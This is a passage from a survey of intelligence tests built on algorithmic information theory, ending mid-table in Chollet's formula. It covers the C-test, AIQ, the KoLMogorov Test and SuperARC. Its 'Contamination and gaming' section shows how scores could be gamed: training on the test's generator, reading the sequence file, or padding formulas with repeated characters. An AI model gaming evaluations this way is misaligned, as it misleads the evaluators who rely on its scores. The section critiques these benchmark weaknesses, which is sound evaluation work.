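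*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) accepted that the C-test covers at most part of intelligence. When the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to evaluate their systems with IQ tests, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) replied that relatively simple programs could already pass some of them. The C-test has the same problem despite its mathematical basis, because its items have the same form as the ones that Sanghi and Dowe's program solved.

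### The anytime intelligence test

A letter series stays the same whatever the person does, so it cannot test exploration or planning. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore turned to interactive environments like those in Legg and Hutter's definition. They wanted a test that would work for any system, at any level of ability and any speed. It would also be an "anytime" test, meaning that examiners could stop it at any point and get a rough score, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran.

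Drawing environments at random with probability $2^{-K}$ turned out to be a poor way to build such a test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimated that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would carry about 95 percent of the weight. Many of these would give the same reward whatever the agent did, so every agent would score the same on them.

High complexity does not make an environment difficult either. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment in which the agent has two actions at each step and only one exact sequence of $n$ actions leads to a complicated part. If $n$ is 20, an agent that acts at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching that part. Almost every agent would find the environment simple, although its program is long.

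They propose several restrictions on the environments. At every point, at least two courses of action must lead to different total rewards within a fixed number of steps. Draughts breaks this rule because a player can reach positions in which every move loses. Scoring a loss after 45 moves higher than a loss after 25 would fix this. Rewards should also be balanced so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero. Each environment must respond within a time limit.

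The test then adapts the complexity of the environments to the agent's level, as some computerised exams do for people. This saves time and avoids having to decide in advance how much weight to give simple environments.

### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) built a simplified version of this test, without the adaptation, and gave it to 20 people and a standard learning algorithm called *Q-learning*. The people were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation and adjusts an entry slightly after each reward. It is closely related to the simple table-keeping agents that Legg and Hutter ranked.

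The test resembles a small board game. The player moves between cells, and random connections determine which cell each action leads to. Two other characters, Good and Evil, repeat the same fixed sequence of moves, but Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones. The player can see both characters and has to work out which one is Good, find the pattern in its moves and follow it. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used neutral symbols for the characters, since a skull for Evil would have given people an unfair hint.

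Each test had seven boards, with 3 to 9 cells. The player had 20 moves on the smallest board and 80 on the largest, with 350 moves across all seven, which takes a person a little over 20 minutes. The score was the average reward per move, between −1 and 1. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated a board's complexity by compressing the sequence of moves with an ordinary file compressor and measuring the length of the result.

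| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation of reward with complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The people and the machine both did much better than chance, and both earned less when the pattern was more complex. The number of cells made no significant difference. As in the C-test, compressibility predicted difficulty to some extent, here for a machine as well as for people.

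The difference between the two means is not statistically significant. With only 20 people, this alone would not show that people and Q-learning performed equally well, but the reported statistics are consistent with a true human lead of at most about 0.05 at 95 percent confidence. A test of general intelligence should have shown a far larger gap. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that their test was probably not general enough. They add that a test can work for people and for machines separately without measuring both on the same scale.

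Some features of the experiment favoured the algorithm. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had chosen the algorithm's two settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of the same kind. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and Legg and Veness suspect that simple random patterns like the ones Good and Evil followed suit algorithms better than people. Longer sessions might not have helped the people, though, since they found some of the complex patterns very difficult, and Q-learning usually needs many more moves than it had here to reach its best performance.

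If the score is right and people really are no better than Q-learning at this kind of task, then the task is a poor sample of what "intelligence" usually means. Most of a person's advantage over a table of numbers lies in language, knowledge and the ability to apply earlier experience to something new, and a board with random connections and meaningless symbols gives little opportunity to use them.

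### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original definition. Their test, the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* or AIQ, avoids the main computational obstacle by never calculating an environment's complexity. It draws random programs and uses each one as an environment. As with Solomonoff's prior, short programs come up more often, so the weights of the universal intelligence formula arise from the sampling itself. The score is a plain average over $N$ programs:

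$$\text{AIQ} = \frac{V_1 + V_2 + \cdots + V_N}{N}.$$

Here $V_i$ is the reward that the agent actually earned with the $i$-th program as its environment.

The reference machine runs BF, a minimal programming language with eight instructions that move along a tape of cells, change a cell, read, write or loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. The procedure is as follows:

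1. Draw random instructions until the symbol that ends a program comes up.
2. Delete pointless code, such as a step right followed immediately by a step left.
3. Discard the program if it lacks an instruction to read or to write, or if it needs more than 1,000 computing steps in any round.
4. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of rounds. In each round the program can read the agent's actions, and it writes a reward from −100 to 100 and then an observation.
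5. Repeat with the sign of every reward reversed.
6. Average the rewards over all programs.

For example, the program `,..` reads the agent's action and writes it out twice, as the reward and as the observation. The agent gets the most reward by always choosing the action with the highest number, or the lowest in the run where the signs of the rewards are reversed. If a program gives the same rewards whatever the agent does, the two runs cancel out. An agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

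Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. Random ignores both observations and rewards. Freq usually repeats the action with the best average reward and ignores observations. Q(0) and Q(λ), two versions of Q-learning, use observations, and HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a practical approximation to AIXI that learns to predict the environment from recent history and plans by simulating possible futures. In each test, every agent except MC-AIXI, which was much slower, was run on 10,000 sampled programs.

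With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents finished in the order just given, from Random at zero to MC-AIXI at the top. With fewer rounds, every learning agent scored lower. The others kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Legg and Veness tried to modify it to do equally well in short runs, but failed. The length of the test therefore affects which agent counts as the most intelligent.

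They also varied the machine and the agents:

- With 2, 10 or 20 symbols on the tape in place of 5, the results had the same pattern, although agents learned more slowly when there were more symbols.
- Writing the observation before the reward made no qualitative difference.
- Allowing programs more computing steps per round had no measurable effect.
- MC-AIXI scored higher the more futures it simulated. Letting it use a longer stretch of history appeared to stop helping at a depth of 8, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

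These checks are encouraging, but they are limited because all the machines were minor variants of BF. Legg and Veness acknowledge that their work provides only a single data point on the choice of machine. BF was the first and only machine they tried, which gives them some hope that it is not an unusually favourable one.

A later replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), matched the original results well for Freq and the three Q-learning agents but not for MC-AIXI, so the upper end of the ranking is less certain than the rest. Vadinský's review of practical tests, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), still judged AIQ the most suitable candidate, despite several known limitations.

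The environments are a more basic concern. Almost 40 percent of the sampled programs had at most 10 symbols. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than 5 symbols uninteresting, and many with around 30 seemed incomprehensible to them. To reduce the error of the estimate, they spent more of the testing time on programs whose results varied widely. In a test of HLQ(λ), this halved the share of programs with 10 symbols or fewer, and a correction kept the final average consistent with the original probabilities. This sampling method made the score more precise, but it did not clarify what a high-scoring agent could do.

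### Choosing more meaningful tasks

In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed testing agents on games drawn from a specialised description language instead of on arbitrary programs. Games are easy to score, and people already find them interesting. An agent would have a fixed time budget for each game and would decide when to stop practising and start being scored, so that it wouldn't lose points for early mistakes made while exploring thoroughly. The score would be an average over completed games, since a sum would favour agents that play badly but extremely fast. They present this as a sketch of a benchmark. The description language would largely serve as the reference machine, because it determines which games are short to describe and therefore common in the test.

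*C-tests revisited* keeps the general framework but redefines difficulty. In the C-test, the program that generates a series is also its solution, so one number measures the complexity of both. In an interactive environment, the two complexities can be very different. A maze with a long description may have a simple solution, such as always turning left. The paper therefore defines a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest agent that performs acceptably on it. An agent whose program is 80 bits long then fails every task of difficulty above 80, because if it succeeded, the difficulty would be at most 80. Adding up an agent's results at each difficulty therefore gives a finite score without weights that favour simple tasks. However, measuring difficulty this way requires finding the shortest acceptable agent, and even a search through all agents of up to 200 bits would be far out of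 reach.

Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, use a similar idea of difficulty. Despite the shared initials, their framework is a separate proposal and does not extend the test by Legg and Veness. They consider random sampling impractical, because it rarely produces a complex task and the programs need not resemble any real problem. Their alternative takes existing tests and measures two properties of them:

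- *Complexity* is the size of the smallest agent that reaches a given level of performance, added up over all levels. To estimate it, Pereyda and Holder train many neural networks of random sizes and note the smallest one that reaches each level.
- *Dissimilarity* compares two tests by training a system on mixtures of them in different proportions. If the results depart from a straight line between its scores on the two tests alone, the tests are dissimilar.

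Each test then becomes a point in a space, with its complexity as the distance from the origin. An agent's performance on the test, from 0 to 1, scales that distance, and the quotient is the volume enclosed by the origin and the resulting points. Adding a near-copy of an existing test hardly changes the volume, whereas in a simple average it would count as much as any other test.

Pereyda and Holder tried this on four sets of images and on CartPole, in which a system must balance a pole on a moving cart. The estimated complexities followed the expected order, with CartPole lowest and a set of images in 100 categories highest. When they duplicated a set of handwritten digits, the complexity stayed the same, but their entropy estimate rose in proportion to the number of copies because they had added up the entropy of each image separately. A good compressor would store the images once and specify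 the copies in a few bits, so the result doesn't support their conclusion that compressibility is an inadequate guide to complexity.

Pereyda and Holder then tested networks of different sizes on 16 variants of a three-dimensional CartPole. The quotient ranked the networks in the same order as their mean performance but was almost zero for those with a single layer, even though their mean performance was much higher. They infer that these networks succeeded only on variants that were easy or too similar to one another. Part of the effect is geometric, because in a space of ten dimensions, an agent that performs half as well as another on every test encloses about a thousandth of the volume.

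Finally, they compared five systems, four of them from other institutions, on three of the variants. The baseline system had the lowest mean score but ranked higher by the quotient, so the method can change a ranking. Showing that the new ranking is better would require an independent measure of the systems' ability, such as their results on tasks outside the test.

### Why the tests stayed with small agents

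None of these trials involved a large language model, and Pereyda and Holder leave such models to future work. For AIQ, cost partly explains the omission. Running ten thousand programs for 100,000 rounds each takes a billion actions per agent, which would cost $100,000 even at a hundredth of a cent per action. An evaluator could use shorter runs, but the results for MC-AIXI suggest that this might change the ranking. The test that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave to people took only 350 moves, so cost cannot explain why it wasn't given to language models.

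The tests are also better suited to systems such as Q-learning, which starts each environment with an empty table and improves as rewards arrive. A language model has done nearly all its learning before the test begins, and during the test it usually learns only from the record of earlier rounds in its input. Its knowledge helps little in a random BF program, where the symbols have no meaning. A low score would be hard to interpret, since the same model might write excellent software. A high score would be evidence that the model can learn from abstract rewards, but an evaluator concerned about cyberattacks would still have to test for that ability separately.

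The trials gave evaluators little reason to put up with these difficulties. They showed that calculated complexity can predict which patterns people and algorithms find hard, and that a sampled version of universal intelligence can rank simple learning agents sensibly. But the one direct comparison with people did not detect an obvious difference in ability, and no trial showed that a higher score predicts success on practical tasks. Hernández-Orallo's later chapter for the OECD, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, takes a different approach and describes AI systems by 14 separate abilities.

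Sequence tasks like those in the C-test are much easier to give to a language model, which can read a sequence and reply with a rule in a single exchange. Later tests, such as SuperARC and the one by Yoran and colleagues, use sequences this way.

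## Asking models to write the shortest program

The *KoLMogorov Test*, which Yoran and colleagues released in March 2025, applies the definition of Kolmogorov complexity almost literally. A language model receives a sequence of numbers and has to print it with the shortest program it can write. The examiner runs the program, and if the output matches the original sequence, a shorter program earns a better score. The examiner does not need to know the best answer, so questions can come from any file. For the C-test, by contrast, Hernández-Orallo first had to find the simplest explanation of every series.

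### How the scoring works

The 320-bit program for the sequence of 74 numbers described earlier has six lines:

| Line of the program | Numbers produced | Bits to store directly | Bits in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the irregular opening | 22 | 176 | 181 |
| Count from 110 to 173 in steps of 3 | 22 | 176 | 24 |
| Count from 156 to 163 | 8 | 64 | 21 |
| Count from 182 to 252 in steps of 5 | 15 | 120 | 24 |
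| Copy part of the opening | 7 | 56 | 23 |
| Join the five parts | – | – | 47 |
| **Total** | **74** | **592** | **320** |

Naming a command in this language takes about 5 bits, and writing out a number from 0 to 255 takes 8. Listing the irregular opening in a program therefore takes slightly more bits than storing its numbers directly, so all of the compression comes from the four parts that follow a rule.

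That language was Yoran and colleagues' own. The general-purpose models they tested wrote Python instead, and Yoran and colleagues compressed each Python program with gzip before measuring it. They report three scores:

- *Accuracy* is the share of sequences that the model's programs reproduce exactly.
- *Compression rate* is the length of the stored description divided by the length of the sequence, so lower is better. If the program is wrong, the examiner stores the sequence itself. One extra bit records which of the two it is. The program above has a rate of 321/592, or 0.54, and a wrong program would have had a rate just above 1.
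- *Precision* covers only correct programs and compares their size with that of the gzipped sequence. A value below 1 means that the programs beat gzip.

A model that always wrote out the whole input would have perfect accuracy without compressing anything, so accuracy means little without one of the other two scores.

### Mostly copying

Yoran and colleagues took a megabyte each of speech in three formats, Wikipedia text, human DNA and artificial sequences, and cut the data into pieces of at most 128 numbers. The artificial sequences were the outputs of random programs in their own language. They tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 from Meta, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early model that reasons before it answers. They also trained two small models of their own, called SeqCoder, specifically for the task. The table shows accuracy in percent:

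| Data | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | o1-mini | SeqCoder 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 35.6 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 0.0 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 15.0 | 36.4 | 42.0 | 0.1 |
| Speech, main features only | 29.6 | 83.8 | 81.4 | 0.1 |
| DNA | 24.8 | 50.3 | 57.4 | 0.0 |
| Text | 6.5 | 54.2 | 44.4 | 0.0 |
| Artificial | 33.3 | 44.7 | 47.0 | 92.5 |

The general-purpose models in this table all date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores do not indicate what models can do at the end of 2026. Yoran and colleagues set up a public leaderboard so that others could add later models.

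Accuracy on the artificial sequences did follow general ability, rising from 8.5 percent for the smallest Llama model to 18 and then 33.3 percent for the larger ones. But GPT-4o's correct programs were 1.3 to 1.9 times the size of the gzipped sequence, depending on the data, and no general-purpose model got this ratio, or precision, below 1 on any kind of data.

Yoran and colleagues read 25 correct programs for each kind of data from Llama 405B and GPT-4o. On real data, more than 95 percent of these programs contained the input itself, sometimes split into several lists that the program rejoined. On artificial sequences only 20 percent did so, and the rest used patterns in the data. The accuracy figures for speech, DNA and text therefore mostly measure how reliably a model copies 128 numbers. This explains why longer sequences were harder. Llama 405B's accuracy on 8-bit speech fell from 47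 percent for sequences of 16 numbers to 14 percent for 128, while gzip compressed the longer sequences better because they contained more repetition.

Many of the wrong programs were based on a reasonable idea but contained a slip, such as the wrong number of repetitions. With Wikipedia text, some models worked out that the numbers stood for characters and wrote out the passage, but often with a small mistake, and a single wrong character makes a program count as a complete failure. o1-mini had a similar problem. Fewer of its programs ran than GPT-4o's, but 70 percent of those that ran were correct, against 63 percent for GPT-4o, so the two models' overall accuracy was almost the same.

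The test therefore requires models both to find a rule and to write an exact program for it. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) isolates the second skill. Models get a known compression algorithm and must work out what it does to an input, or undo it, across 1,000 examples built from 250 inputs. A model could get every example right without discovering a pattern itself.

### Trained for the test

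The SeqCoder models learned from up to a million pairs of artificial sequences and the programs that generated them. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, reached a compression rate of 0.38 on new artificial sequences. Gzip reached 0.59 even when it compressed the whole megabyte at once, and arithmetic coding with a language model reached 0.45. SeqCoder also has the advantage that the receiver needs only the short program, not the gigabytes of model weights that the language-model method requires.

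SeqCoder was almost always wrong on real data, though there was some transfer to very short sequences. A 1.5-billion-parameter version trained on only 10,000 pairs wrote correct programs for 27 percent of speech sequences of 16 numbers. For sequences of 128 numbers, more than 99 percent of its programs made an error within the first 16.

Yoran and colleagues conclude that progress on real data may need new methods, but the data may also have contained little that a short program could use. Language-model predictions compress 128-byte pieces of 16-bit speech to about 70% of their size, so the recordings clearly contain regularities. These are statistical, however, and a program that used them would need to contain a speech predictor as well as the encoded data, which would take far more than 128 bytes. For most such pieces, the shortest Python program may well be one that lists the numbers,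 in which case a low score would reflect the data more than the model.

This also weakens the claim that the test can never saturate. Yoran and colleagues base that claim on the fact that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so a shorter program may always exist. But each sequence in a fixed set has a shortest program, and scores stop improving once models have found them all. Evaluators would not know whether this had happened. Yoran and colleagues suggest using longer sequences if models master the current ones, which would leave more room for improvement.

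The choice of reference machine has a large effect here too. Yoran and colleagues measured the smaller SeqCoder's programs under several encodings. As plain text, the programs were more than five times the size of the data, a compression rate of 5.26. Gzip reduced the rate to 0.59, and the code designed for the language made the programs smaller still. Evaluators can compare models fairly by fixing the encoding, but the resulting number is meaningful only for that encoding.

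### Estimating complexity from small machines

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) presents a test for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. It criticizes gzip and similar compressors for detecting only statistical patterns, and instead estimates the complexity of short strings by running an enormous number of tiny programs.

The idea behind this *Coding Theorem Method* is that a simple string is the output of many programs. In a class of 177,591 small programs that *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) examines, for example, there are only 3,945 different outputs over the first 40 symbols. The method runs all the Turing machines up to a certain small size and counts how often each string comes out:

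$$\text{CTM}(x) = -\log_2(\text{share of the halting machines that print } x).$$

If one in 1,024 halting machines prints a string, the method estimates that string's complexity at 10 bits. It uses the relation $M(x) \approx 2^{-K(x)}$ from Solomonoff's theory in reverse, to infer a string's complexity from how often it occurs. Mathematicians know the maximum number of steps a machine this small can take before halting. A machine that runs longer will never halt, so the method can safely discard it.

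The number of machines grows so fast with their size that this works only for short strings. For longer ones, the *Block Decomposition Method* cuts the string into blocks, looks up each different block in a stored table and adds a small amount for repetitions:

$$\text{BDM}(x) = \sum_i \big(\text{CTM}(x_i) + \log_2 m_i\big),$$

where block $x_i$ occurs $m_i$ times. If a block has an estimated complexity of 20 bits, eight copies of it in a row cost 23 bits.

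Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that changing the block size can change which of two sequences counts as more complex, and that the method can miss patterns that cross block boundaries. They also say that with limited computing power it behaves like entropy on long strings, so it would presumably rate a long string of digits of π about as complex as a series of die rolls. It improves on gzip much more for strings of a dozen or so symbols than for long data.

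### The SuperARC score

The main test consists of 100 short binary sequences. A model has to give a formula that reproduces each one, and every correct answer falls into one of three classes. For the sequence 0101010101, they would look something like this:

- *Print*: write out 0101010101.
- *Ordinal*: put a 1 in positions 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a 0 everywhere else.
- *Neither*: repeat 01 five times.

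Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues treat a print as a failure to understand the sequence, and an ordinal answer as only slightly better. If $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_3$ are the shares of answers in the classes "neither", "ordinal" and "print", the score is

$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}.$$

Wrong answers add nothing. Each $\delta$ measures average compression for the class. For a single answer, it is the hyperbolic tangent of the ratio of the sequence's complexity to the formula's, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. $\delta$ is 0.762 when the formula is as complex as the sequence and 0.964 when it is half as complex.

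GPT-4.5 had the highest score of the 28 language models. All 100 of its answers were correct and ordinal, with $\delta_2 = 0.419$, so its score was $0.419 \times 1/10 = 0.042$. A $\delta$ of 0.419 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.45, so its formulas were typically more than twice as complex as the sequences. GPT-4o mini printed every sequence, which only copies the input. Its $\delta$ was 0.762, but division by 100 reduced its score to 0.008. GPT-4.5 therefore did worse than GPT-4o mini on the test's measure of compression, but ranked first because an ordinal answer has ten times the weight of a print.

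Before adding the weights, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues considered a version of the score that simply adds up $\delta_1\rho_1$, $\delta_2\rho_2$ and $\delta_3\rho_3$. The last column applies it to their results:

| Model | Neither | Ordinal | Print | Wrong | Score φ | Without class weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 | 0.419 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 | 0.344 |
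| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 | 0.330 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 | 0.087 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 | 0.762 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Without the weighting, the model that only copied comes first. There are good reasons to penalise copying, but the factors of 10 and 100 do not follow from algorithmic information theory, and they determine most of the ranking. Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 have the same score although one was wrong four times as often as the other. Six answers in the top class supplied most of Claude 3.5's total.

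The penalty also conflicts with the theory in some cases. The binary sequences in this work are either highly regular sequences, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues call "climbers", or random ones. Printing is the best possible answer for a random sequence, but it can add at most a hundredth of the maximum. Ordinal answers can also be good. If a sequence of a thousand digits has a single 1, giving the position of that 1 is an excellent compression.

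An entry for AIXI and the two complexity methods tops the published ranking with a perfect 1.000, but it is not a result in the same sense as the others. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that their method "would achieve perfect scores" and that it excels by design. Nobody can run AIXI. The Coding Theorem Method has stored small programs for short strings and also supplies the measure of complexity, so its answers are scored against its own measure. The entry defines the top of the scale, and its lead over the language models is not evidence that the method is more intelligent.

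### Fifteen models with no correct answers

GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored zero because all their answers were wrong, as did 12 other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models can regress in basic algorithmic reasoning while they improve on tests designed around human abilities. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), about an earlier version of the work, had reported that newer models occasionally did worse than their predecessors and suggested that developers were optimising for human-centred tests. Hector Zenil, the senior author, defended this interpretation in Nautilus' interview *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026).

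Two pieces of evidence suggest that the decline is real. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also found that newer versions did worse in separate experiments where models wrote formulas or Python scripts for sequences of integers. The scores also hardly changed when they recalculated them on repeated random samples of the 100 sequences. They add that their findings rest on broad failures, not on small differences in estimated complexity. This is true of the zeros, because a wrong answer scores zero under any complexity estimate.

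The resampling, however, cannot rule out a problem with the prompt or with how the examiners checked answers, because these were the same for every sequence. It tests only whether the result depends on which of the sequences are used. If a model gets all 100 answers wrong, it will score zero on every possible sample of them, whatever caused the errors.

A lack of ability does not easily explain a score of zero, because a model could have avoided it by copying the input. GPT-4o is the most informative case because Yoran and colleagues also tested it. In their experiment, it wrote working programs for 45 percent of new artificial sequences, and most of the correct programs they examined used the pattern. It also reproduced between 36 and 84 percent of the real sequences, depending on the data, although most of these were 128 numbers long. In SuperARC, it reproduced none of 100 short strings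 of zeros and ones, while the smaller GPT-4o mini reproduced all of them. The two models came out within months of each other, so this difference is not a decline between generations.

A change in how models respond would explain the pattern better. Suppose that an older model copies the sequence, while a newer one responds to the word "formula" by proposing a general rule and gets a digit wrong. The older model scores 0.008 and the newer one scores 0. The newer model has attempted what the test is supposed to reward, but it gets the same score as a model that can't do anything. The newer models may also have given their answers in a form that the examiners' procedure did not evaluate correctly.

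The prompt makes both explanations more plausible. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues used the simplest prompt they could, without examples, to avoid helping the models. They acknowledge that prompts considerably affect how well models write code. A minimal prompt doesn't specify whether the examiner wants an exact reproduction, a short expression or a rule that continues the sequence, so different models may interpret the task differently.

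Results on other tests do not suggest a general decline in the ability to infer rules. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system in which GPT-5.2 wrote a program to solve each of the visual puzzles in the ARC tests, and the system ran the code and corrected errors. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 90 percent on the second version of those tests by November 2026. These systems often had more help than a single minimal prompt, so their scores do not prove that the same models would do well on SuperARC, but they do make a loss of basic pattern recognition very unlikely.

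The zeros are therefore much more likely to be an artefact of the prompt, the answer format or the scoring than a regression in the models. Evaluators could test this fairly easily by giving old and new models the same sequences, asking for a runnable program, explaining how they will score it, and letting the models check the program's output before answering. If the newer models still could not reproduce short strings, the case for a regression would be much stronger.

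### Why SuperARC leaves out integers

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also tried the test with 90 sequences of integers. The models did much better than on binary sequences, with more answers in the top class and higher scores. The researchers attribute this to memory. A model that has seen the Fibonacci numbers thousands of times can name the formula without inferring anything. Binary sequences are less likely to appear in training data together with a formula, so the researchers used only these for the final score.

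The concern is legitimate, since recall and inference can produce the same answer. But higher scores on integers are not by themselves evidence of recall. Models may also do better because the pattern is easier to see in integers, or because a formula is a more natural answer to a sequence like 3, 6, 12, 24 than to a string of bits. Removing questions because models answer them correctly would make any test look difficult.

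Testing models on new integer sequences from random programs would show whether they infer the patterns or recall memorised sequences. Yoran and colleagues' artificial data are of this kind. The models they tested in 2025 could not have memorised those sequences but still found and used the patterns in some of them, so at least part of the success on integers is probably inference.

### Does progress require symbolic methods?

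SuperARC ends with the broader claim that AI can progress further only if developers combine language models with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and programs. It argues that successful prediction is equivalent to compression by programs, which covers more regularities than statistical compression does. It also reports an experiment in which three models specialised in time series predicted the next digit of binary sequences, with complexity methods as the reference. All three did no better than chance on random sequences, as expected. On regular sequences, Lag-Llama was right 70 percent of the time and the other two barely 50 percent.

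The theorem does not support the conclusion about how to build AI. It implies that a good predictor has to find short programs where they exist, but it does not specify what kind of system can find them. A neural network that writes a correct program has found an algorithmic description, whatever went on inside it. The experiment is also narrow, because the complexity methods themselves had identified its regular sequences as simple, and time-series forecasting models are not the strongest systems for discovering rules.

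Zenil takes a more moderate position in his interview with Nautilus than the article does. He said that the deep-learning school, which expects pattern matching and more data to suffice, now seemed "more right than I believed at the beginning". He accepted that AI systems had recently solved old mathematical problems in a very creative way, but credited this partly to symbolic tools connected to the language models. If a system with such tools counts as the hybrid he recommends, then he is recommending roughly what developers already do, and a fair test of frontier systems would have to let them use these tools.

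### Contamination and gaming

Program-writing tests appeal to evaluators partly because they seem hard to cheat on. Models may have seen a fixed benchmark's questions during training (*contamination*), but an examiner can easily generate millions of new sequences, an advantage both groups of researchers emphasise. Yoran and colleagues add that their compression score produces no false positives, because the examiner runs every program and counts its length. They even claim that nobody can game the score.

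New questions prevent a model from memorising answers, but a developer can still train a model on other questions from the same generator. SeqCoder, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way, was correct on 92.5 percent of new sequences from its generator, twice the accuracy of GPT-4o, but failed on nearly everything else. An evaluator who saw only the results on generated sequences would have ranked it far above models that were more capable in almost every other way. Yoran and colleagues expect that models trained on synthetic data or by reinforcement learning could also come to rely on memorised solutions. Keeping the generator secret or changing it regularly would help, but scores from different generators are not directly comparable.

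The length of the shortest program also depends on what the program may use. Yoran and colleagues do not count the code in Python's standard library, which is reasonable as long as every model has the same library. A program that could open the file containing the sequence would give the correct output and be shorter than any program that generates the sequence itself, so the examiner has to run the programs without access to such files or to the internet.

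Another weakness of SuperARC is that $\delta$ rewards a formula for being regular, not for being short. To compare sequences and formulas of different sizes, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues adjust each estimate of complexity for length. A string that repeats one symbol gets the lowest possible value, and the most irregular string of the same length gets the highest. A model could therefore append a comment of a thousand identical characters to a correct formula, which would lower the formula's adjusted complexity and raise its $\delta$ while making the description much longer. An examiner could delete comments before scoring, but a model could hide the same padding in an unused variable. Counting the total length of the program, as Yoran and colleagues do, removes the incentive to pad.

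## Chollet's measure of learning efficiency and the ARC tests

The tests described so far have had little influence on how developers compare frontier models, but one set of tests with roots in the same theory has had a great deal. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The paper defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill and introduces a collection of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the tests, puts the definition more simply in *ARC-AGI Series*, as how quickly a system can learn new skills.

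### Why Chollet rejects skill scores

Chollet argues that with enough hand-written rules or training data, a developer can make a system excel at almost any fixed task, and the system's score then reflects the developer's effort more than the system's ability to learn. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat champion players at the video game Dota 2 after about 45,000 years of simulated play. People learn the game in far less time, but a score for playing strength does not measure this difference.

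Legg and Hutter's score has the same problem, because it adds up an agent's rewards regardless of how the agent got the ability to earn them. Leike and Hutter's stored table of AIXI's moves gets nearly the maximum Legg-Hutter score, but it would score close to zero on Chollet's definition.

Chollet also rejects the aim of testing agents on all computable environments, because even human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but bad at finding a long one, although the two problems look alike mathematically. Chollet therefore thinks a test should state which tasks it covers and assume roughly the knowledge that people are born with.

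One objection is that this makes people the standard again, which Hernández-Orallo and others had used algorithmic information theory to avoid. Chollet accepts that consequence, which is reasonable for a test meant to compare machines with people. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. A more practical objection is that a skill can be used in the same ways however much data it took to learn. A model that learned to attack computer networks from an enormous amount of data is as dangerous today as one that learned it from a single manual. Learning efficiency matters more for what a system might learn later.

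### The formula

Let $S$ be the shortest program that performs a task to the required standard, and let $K(S \mid X)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $S$ when it has $X$ as an input. If $X$ contains everything needed to work out $S$, this length is close to zero. Chollet defines three quantities, each as a share of $K(S)$:

- *Priors* are what the system already knows about the solution before it starts on the task: $P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid M_0)}{K(S)}$, where $M_0$ is the system at the start.
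- *Experience* is the relevant new information that training offers, added up over all steps: $E = \frac{1}{K(S)}\sum_t \big[K(S \mid M_t) - K(S \mid M_t, D_t)\big]$, where $D_t$ is the data that the system receives at step $t$. Data that are irrelevant, or that the system has already absorbed, count for nothing.
- *Generalization difficulty* is how much of the solution is still missing for someone who has the system's initial knowledge and the simplest program $R$ that does best on the training examples: $GD = \frac{K(S \mid R, M_0)}{K(S)}$.

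For one task and one course of training, the central quantity is $GD/(P+E)$. Suppose that the solution takes 100 bits and that three systems all reach the required standard:

| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Well-prepared system |
|---|---|---|---|
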